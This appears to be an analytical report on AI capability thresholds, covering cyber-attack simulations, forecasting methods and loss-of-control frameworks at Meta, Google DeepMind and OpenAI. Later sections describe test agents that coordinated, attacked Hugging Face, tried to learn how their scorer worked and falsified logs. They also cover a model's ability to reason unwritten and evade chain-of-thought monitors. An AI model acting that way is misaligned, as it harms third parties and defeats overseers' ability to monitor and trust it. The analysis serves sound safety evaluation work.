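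Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. The more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not. A thinking version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432.

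The older models did worse on long tasks than their first-step accuracy, multiplied across the steps, would predict. Extrapolating from those long-task results would still have underestimated the thinking models, because a change in method had removed one cause of failure.

### AISI's simulated network attack

The 32 steps in these examples match The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over 10 attempts and never finished.

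AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from May, when a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six isn't strong evidence of improvement by itself, because a gap that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. But the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

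Before April, a tester who counted only finished attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that couldn't take the first step. Milestone scoring showed that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the attack. That was a useful warning, because a model that could finish arrived about two months after Opus 4.6. But this is only one case, and nobody could have predicted from an average of 16 steps how soon the next model would arrive or how good it would be.

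An average also doesn't show where a model stops. If every step were equally hard and the model had to do them in order, an average of 16 steps would imply a 22 per cent chance of finishing, and an average of 22 would imply 46 per cent. The actual rates were 0 and 30 per cent. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain both gaps, but so could a few late steps that are much harder than the rest. A model that completes exactly 16 steps every time is probably stuck on the next one and might need only a single new skill, while a model that completes anywhere from 4 to 30 is unreliable and needs to make fewer mistakes throughout.

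Cooling Tower shows why it matters where a model gets stuck. AISI built it to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the parts that involved ordinary computers, so the failure was little evidence either way about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A reader who saw only the score might have concluded that it was bad at such attacks.

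AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker started inside the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but does not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. Completing more steps in these simulations is good evidence of progress towards attacking weakly defended networks, but attacking well-defended ones may require different steps.

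A test can also be too easy to show progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, points out that a benchmark can't distinguish between models that are all far below or all far above its level of difficulty. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100 per cent on the hacking benchmark Cybench, according to the *Cybench* web page, which reproduces Anthropic's results. That score made the two models look equal, although only one of them could finish The Last Ones.

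### Forty per cent by recall or by a general method

Ignoring how a model got its score can also make the next model look more dangerous than it will be. Suppose two models each solve 40 of 100 published hacking challenges. The first has memorised 40 published solutions and can't solve anything else. The second has never seen the solutions but has a general method for finding flaws, which works on 40 per cent of challenges.

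The testers then write 100 new challenges, ten of which closely resemble published ones. The model that relies on recall solves those ten, while the model with the general method solves about 40. A company that expected the recall model to repeat its old score would overestimate its ability by a factor of four.

The gap between the first model's scores on old and new challenges could grow with the next generation. If the developer trains a successor on more published solutions, its score on the old challenges might rise from 40 to 70 while its score on the new ones stays at ten. Extrapolating from the old challenges would suggest that the generation after that would solve everything. If the second model's method fails only on long programs, a successor that can handle them might score 70 on both sets. Scores on the old challenges would rise by the same amount in both cases, but the danger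 to new targets would increase only in the second.

Testers can often find the difference without looking inside the model. If they gave each model 20 new challenges of the same kind, they would expect two successes from the first and eight from the second. If they treated five or more successes as a sign of a general method, they would classify each model correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

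A model that recalled some answers may also be able to solve the problems another way. When Nadgir and colleagues removed the shortcuts from CORE-Bench, the best agents still scored close to 100 per cent. A company that dismissed a score because the model had recalled some answers, without testing it on new tasks, could therefore miss a general ability.

### Looking for the skills that come first

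In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) proposes replacing companies' capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities". He thinks existing thresholds have too few levels and are worded too loosely for people to agree on when a model has reached them. He also thinks outsiders can't easily check them or compare one company's with another's. He wants standards bodies to draw up the list, and suggests the Frontier Model Forum could work out an initial agreement among companies.

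Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of this proposal and a related one, defines precursory capabilities as smaller skills that a model needs before it can gain a more dangerous ability. They are "but for" skills, meaning that a certain action would be impossible without them. The proposal arranges them on a scale from basic skills to those closest to catastrophe. Developers would report each one to a government institute as soon as they found it, without waiting for a model to reach the final threshold.

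Listing the skills a model would need partly defines the capability by process again, because the list assumes something about how the model would reach the outcome. A new model might find a route that doesn't require those skills, just as it might avoid the bottlenecks hypothesized in biological proxy tests.

A model that has a necessary skill may still be far from dangerous. If a harm requires five skills and a model has four, it might gain the fifth next month or in ten years. To use the first four as a warning, a company would need records of how long the last skill has usually taken to appear. Apollo Research suggests that precursory capabilities would give clearer early warning, but it offers no such records and no test of how well the warnings would work.

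Even a model with every necessary skill may be unable to combine them. The security company Irregular says in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on each of four skills tested separately. Multiplying the scores gives a predicted success rate of 66 per cent on a task that requires all four, but the real rate might be 10 per cent if the model loses track of its earlier work.

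Irregular, which sells this kind of testing, says that tests of single tasks underestimate risk because they hide failures to combine skills. Hiding these failures would normally lead testers to overestimate what the current model can do, but it could also lead them to underestimate the next one. If a model lacks only the ability to combine skills, a general improvement in planning could make many attacks possible at once, with little change in the scores for separate skills.

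### Trends and early-warning margins

Forecasters can also extend a trend in results without asking which skill is missing. AISI measures the results needed for such a forecast in cybersecurity. Like METR, it calculates time horizons, but for hacking tasks and at a success rate of 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI says that its curve describes past results and is not a prediction. The curve could fit those results well and still be a poor guide to how capable the next two models would be.

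Companies can allow for this kind of progress by setting an early-warning margin, which means acting when a model reaches some level below the dangerous one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete ten-hour tasks, and the company tests its models every six months. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months, it will grow by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, so the company should act at about six hours. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow by a factor of 2.4, and the company should act at about four hours. A margin based on AISI's November estimate would have been too small by February.

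A wider margin gives more protection against a sudden jump, but the company has to pay for safeguards earlier, perhaps for a danger that never arrives. The margin should also apply to a quantity that changes fairly steadily. In the 32-step example, an alarm set at a 10 per cent chance of finishing might not go off before a model reaches 50 per cent, because the next model could pass both levels at once. An alarm set at an average of eight completed steps would probably go off at least one generation earlier.

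The computing budget also affects the trend. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more text to work with than usual, sometimes a thousand times as much, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress, and may understate it more with each generation.

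AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates its time-horizon trend, compared with 100 million for The Last Ones. It accepts that this limit understates what models can do, but without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The fixed limit is reasonable for comparing generations of models, but the higher one is more relevant for deciding how close a well-funded attacker is to success.

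### One curve, several predictions

Two forecasters who agree on every past result can still disagree about the future if they assume that different processes produced those results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute of work that a task would take a human. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task grew longer by a fixed amount, and the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time would be about a third of the length it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a bigger gap, with the 80 per cent lengths only a sixth to a quarter as long.

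In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton which suggests that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. But two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty in their estimates of the length of task a model can complete 99 per cent of the time. This difference matters for replacing human researchers, who often need reliable help, but less for a criminal who can try again after each failure.

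The apparent fall in risk may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and half carry a 10 per cent risk. The average risk at the start is 5.5 per cent a minute. After 30 minutes, most attempts on the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is only about 1.5 per cent a minute, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed.

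*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't separate these explanations, however well testers measure it. Repeated attempts at each task can help, because a model's results on the same task agree more often when the tasks vary widely in difficulty. Zhao found no good evidence in METR's data that the risk of failure falls within a task. For the five most capable models in an older set of results, there was evidence against a constant or falling average risk. But that finding relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the result for newer data depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. A better test would give models the same task at several lengths.

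### How accurate the forecasts have been

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on 38 models. They fitted each method to older models, then checked how well it predicted newer models' scores on six benchmarks. None of the methods used information about how a model solves problems.

| How the method predicts a benchmark score | Typical error, using release date | Typical error, using training compute |
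|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| By first predicting users' ratings of the model's answers | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| By first predicting a general score based on many benchmarks | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

The best method was off by about eight percentage points, which is good for a forecast that starts with only a date. It did better than extending the trend on a single benchmark because it also used results from other benchmarks. Freiesleben's proposal also relies on the idea that a pattern across many tasks is more informative than one score.

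Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the best scores for January 2026 from users' ratings, because more models had them. For Cybench, they predicted 55 per cent with simple scaffolding and 66 per cent with the best available. The actual scores were higher. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 per cent of the challenges with ten attempts at each, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored 89 per cent with one attempt. Anthropic left out 5 of the 40 challenges, but Opus 4.5 would have scored 78 per cent even if it had failed all five.

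The comparison isn't exact, since Anthropic used its own test set-up. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecast might be too low because it didn't account for models that spend more computing power on each answer. Past scores contained little information about that change in method. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, they predicted 54 per cent with simple scaffolding and 87 per cent with the best. The 33-point gap is four times the typical error of their best method, so a forecaster has to know what set-up people will use as well as how good the models will be.

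Human forecasters have also done well on benchmarks. In a survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says that it underestimated the AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. These results support the view that people can predict test scores, though some forecasters may have thought about how models work. The results are less encouraging for thresholds that refer to effects in the world, which are more like revenue than test scores.

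Forecasters have a fair case for simply following outcomes. A theory of how models work can be wrong, and a forecaster who waits for one may miss a trend that is clear from the scores. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 207 days. Nguyen and Fithian criticize how METR calculates those lengths but don't dispute that the growth has been exponential. A forecaster who ignored the debate over whether language models can reason and extended this trend would have been right to expect much more capable models.

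Such a forecaster would still have underestimated the speed. METR's doubling time for the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 204 days, which implies about a fourfold increase over the 14 months from March 2025 to May 2026. AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time since late 2024 has been about 4.2 months, which implies a tenfold increase over the same 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the faster growth coincided with a change in how models work.

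Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard for AI to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than METR's will follow the same pattern.

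Outcome trends work best when a test has many tasks of different difficulty, because some are always just within reach of the latest models. METR's tasks are like this, so the trend works rather like milestone scoring. But a capability threshold often describes a single, very difficult outcome, for which every model scores zero until one succeeds. This leaves no trend to extend, so a forecaster has to use easier tasks or intermediate steps and assume something about how they relate to the final outcome.

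Public data may also be too limited to reliably forecast when models will reach even a clearly defined threshold. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when models would reach certain milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It found few models with good records of both their capabilities and the resources used to build them. Testers had changed benchmarks and procedures over time, and many results came from a few sources.

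Companies have better data about their own models and could test whether knowing how a model attempted earlier tasks improves a forecast. Before evaluating each new model, they could write down two predictions, one based only on earlier completion rates and one that also used milestones and transcripts. After several releases, they would know which kind of prediction had been more accurate and whether the difference was worth the time spent reading transcripts.

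## Risks defined by the model's own reasoning and conduct

Most capability thresholds concern a person who uses a model to do harm. With loss of control, the danger comes from the model itself, and companies find the harm much harder to describe in advance. Loss of control could lead to many different catastrophes, and testers can't stage any of them.

Companies can assume that some people will try to misuse a model, so tests for misuse mainly have to show what the model would enable those people to do. When the model itself is the threat, the risk also depends on how likely it is to try:

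**P(harm) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)**

The chance that a model tries something depends on its propensity, and the chance that it succeeds depends on its capability. Suppose one model would try to disable its monitoring in one task out of a million and would succeed in half of its attempts. Another would try in one task out of a thousand but succeed in only one attempt out of a hundred. The less capable model would disable its monitoring 20 times as often, but it would rank as the safer of the two on a test of capability alone.

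### Failures of control at Meta

Meta looks for failures of evaluation and monitoring instead of the final harms because its threat modelling suggests that many paths to loss of control involve the same few failures. Its framework pairs each failure with the abilities that could cause it.

| Control that fails | How it could fail | Abilities Meta looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a model before release | New capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them | Doing an AI researcher's work without help |
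| Evaluating a model before release | Test results keep failing to predict how the model behaves in use | Recognizing a test and its purpose; changing its outputs to satisfy the developer |
| Monitoring a model in operation | The model disables or corrupts its monitors | Recognizing that it is being monitored; interfering with the monitors |
| Monitoring a model in operation | The model avoids detection by changing how it behaves | Recognizing that it is being monitored; making its outputs look compliant |

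The failures in the first column are still outcomes, but most of the abilities in the last column concern what a model can work out about its own situation. Recognizing a test, as Meta defines it, includes working out what the results will mean for the model's release and whether its goals conflict with its evaluators' goals. A model could do all this and answer every question honestly.

Meta begins with fairly simple capability tests, such as whether a model can complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or do a side task that conflicts with its main one without doing the main task much worse. A model that passes any of them faces more realistic tests, such as whether it can identify an evaluation and adapt to it without a monitor noticing. The testers set up these situations to bring the behaviour out, so success shows what a model can do but is little evidence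 of what it would do unprompted.

Meta therefore measures propensity as well. Its example limits are a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, which tests honesty, and at most 50 per cent on another test, Agent Misalignment. These limits are hard to interpret. If the Agent Misalignment score is a rate of misconduct, a model could misbehave in half the scenarios and still be within the limit. That might be tolerable if the scenarios tempt models to misbehave far more than anything in ordinary use does, but someone would have to show this.

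### Instrumental reasoning at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes further than Meta's by including a kind of reasoning in the threshold. A model reaches the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level if its "instrumental reasoning abilities" let it discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting and get around basic oversight. These abilities must be strong enough that the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

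Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve a goal. A model with a harmless goal might still conclude that it would be more likely to achieve that goal if nobody could switch it off. This is the main reason to watch for such reasoning whatever a model's goals are. But a definition based on instrumental reasoning could miss other routes to the same harm. If thousands of copies of a model made the same mistake while running a power grid, people might lose control of the grid even if no copy had reasoned about oversight.

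The phrase "can't rule out" makes the threshold depend partly on the testers. A model could cross it because it had become better at hiding, or because the tests had become less informative. Meta has a similar clause for its harder tests. Such wording makes sense for an ability to avoid detection, because a model that used the ability perfectly would leave no evidence of it. A model therefore isn't cleared just because it fails a test for the ability.

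Google DeepMind has moved cautiously towards using this threshold in decisions. In September 2025, version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* described the levels for misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend) as exploratory and for illustration only, and had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added such criteria, which apply before a model's release and before high-risk uses inside the company, but not to further development.

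Under these criteria, Google DeepMind can accept the risk if its safeguards have reduced it enough, or if the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The company can therefore go ahead with a model that has the ability described in the threshold, without extra safeguards against misalignment, as long as it also considers its security adequate. These criteria separate capability from propensity more clearly than most misuse thresholds do.

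The level is also lower than Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and covers significant harm. The company expects misalignment to become a severe risk at its levels for AI research, which it defines by how much a model speeds up or automates that research. Google DeepMind therefore uses a description of reasoning as an early warning but defines the most severe risk by outcomes.

### OpenAI's research categories

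OpenAI has been more reluctant to set thresholds of this kind. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts several kinds of conduct in "research categories", which are possible sources of severe harm that don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. The categories include sandbagging, undermining safeguards, working autonomously over long periods, and autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI says it is still developing threat models and advanced tests for them.

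OpenAI's caution avoids turning a vague idea into a rule, but it leaves gaps. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cybersecurity was the only category in the 2025 version that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would not have triggered them. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include risk tiers for loss of control, as well as for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

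### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity evaluations, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

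OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model has to break into a restricted computer and retrieve a code. Many had impossible tasks, because nobody could have exploited the flaw they were supposed to use.

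An agent that recognized its task as impossible and stopped would have scored zero for completed tasks, and so would one that spent days helping to attack another company and still found no solution. The score therefore would not have shown whether the attack happened.

#### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than looking for the answers. The agents had already found an unintended way to produce the codes, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the codes. The benchmark would then have recorded successful hacks of software that nobody could have hacked that way.

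The agents' motive matters for preventing another attack, although it made no difference to Hugging Face. If the agents had been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have dealt with much of the problem by protecting the answers better. But agents trying to learn how a scorer works may have the same incentive in any test with hidden marking rules.

Wijk and colleagues inferred the motive largely from the agents' written reasoning, which isn't always a reliable guide. There is some reason to trust it here. Many agents showed interest in altering the record of their actions but not in altering their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. They also wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents.

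#### What the attack shows about propensity

The evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, but the incident also provided evidence of propensity, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, which was 58 per cent of the 1,200 that had found one another and begun communicating. They were a much smaller share of all the agents, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If it launched 20,000, only 3.5 per cent took part. Neither percentage predicts what would happen in ordinary use, where agents have stronger safeguards and fewer impossible tasks.

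The investigation's three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model themselves. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their remit didn't include the questions a company would most need to answer to estimate propensity: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

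An outcome definition can cover an incident like this if it counts outcomes for the victim. The agents used the attack only as a means to an end, but the attack itself was the harm to Hugging Face. A company could define "gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems" as an outcome and test for it in any task, whatever the task's goal. Harm done on the way to a result went unmeasured here, and a tester can often count that harm without knowing how the model reasons.

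### Reasoning that a monitor can't read

Counting harm after it happens isn't enough if the harm could be catastrophic, so companies try to catch bad conduct earlier by having other AI models monitor a model's written reasoning while it works. A monitor can help only if the model writes down the incriminating part of its reasoning. AISI measured two abilities in Astra that could make this monitoring fail, and OpenAI published the results in the model's system card.

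#### Solving problems without writing

AISI put Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. The figure is the time a person would need to solve the problems, not the time Astra spends on them. Astra answers directly, so a monitor has no reasoning to read.

A model that can do only very simple reasoning without writing it down would have to write out any complicated plan to deceive its overseers. The more reasoning a model can do without writing, the less of such a plan a monitor will see. But sabotage, unlike a mathematics problem, usually requires the model to find out about its surroundings and then act on them, and a monitor with access to the model's actions could notice either step.

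Problems that Astra had already seen in training may have inflated AISI's estimate, but another group reached a similar figure with its own tasks, which aren't limited to mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where it would start to fail.

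The agreement makes it less likely that AISI's figure is merely due to contamination. It also suggests that this ability is growing faster than forecasters expected. The same group had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

#### Controlling what it writes

AISI's other measure is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its written reasoning. A tester might tell a model not to use a certain word while working through a problem, then check whether the word appears. Astra followed the constraint in 93 per cent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 per cent.

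A model that can't keep a forbidden word out of its reasoning will probably also struggle to keep out a forbidden plan. If the samples were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would produce five in a row without a slip only about 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for Astra. A monitor that relies on occasional slips would therefore have far fewer chances to catch Astra. AISI found that control over reasoning became much weaker over longer stretches, as it had in earlier models, so a monitor may still do better on long tasks.

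Korbak, Carroll and Baker, who helped to develop this kind of test at OpenAI, compare it to a canary in a mine. They concluded from earlier models that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time, but cautioned that a low score doesn't guarantee that monitors can rely on a model's reasoning. For example, rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make its reasoning misleading, even if the model couldn't change it on request.

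#### Ability to hide and inclination to hide

AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. AISI did not directly test whether Astra does evade monitors, and made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall. It had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which would have been closer to the situation that matters.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, however, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simplest interpretation is that Astra is less inclined to commit misconduct, though better at hiding it. But it would also receive fewer flags if it had become better at avoiding them. OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment results are harder to interpret because models may recognize when they are being evaluated.

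### Objections to thresholds on reasoning

The most basic objection is that these measures are indirect. A 30.9-minute horizon in mathematics indicates a danger only if the ability extends to planning deception, the plan would escape other monitoring, and the model would be inclined to carry it out. Scores on these tests may also rise just because models are becoming more capable in general. A biological proxy test has similar gaps, but its designers know what the final harm is and can study where people fail when trying to cause it.

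Disputes about conduct can also be harder to settle than disputes about results. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) gives an example from February 2026, when safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't demonstrated this ability.

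The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the definition of long-range autonomy. But they used models other than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their conduct can't settle the argument about that model. It is also unclear whether one agent must keep working for days, or whether a group counts if it keeps working as its members change. People could still dispute a threshold such as "completes half of tasks that take a person 40 hours", but the two sides could at least run the same test.

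A threshold on reasoning may also catch harmless models, because situational awareness is useful for ordinary work. An assistant will usually do a better job if it understands which computer it is running on and who will read its output. Suppose 50 models reach Google DeepMind's level and only one would ever undermine its overseers. Banning them all would remove 49 useful models to stop one, so requiring extra monitoring for all 50 would be much easier to justify. Google DeepMind's response is closer to extra monitoring than to a ban. A model at that level must undergo periodic risk assessments, and it gets further safeguards if the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

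Agents can also tamper with checks on how they reached a result. In the Hugging Face incident, at least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in falsifying their records, because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. About 7 per cent made the record show something other than the command they had run. Wijk and colleagues saw only small tests of this technique but couldn't rule out that they had missed more extensive uses. Logs of actions are still harder to fake than written reasoning, and the agents left traces when they set up the deception, but testers should keep a record that agents can't access.

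The hardest problem is how to clear a model that has crossed such a threshold. Google DeepMind can accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities, and Meta sets limits on its tests of honesty and misconduct. But a model reaches these thresholds partly because it may be able to recognize tests and adapt to them, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence. A company could get better evidence from realistic work that the model has no reason to think is a test, as long as its actions are limited and it can't alter the records.
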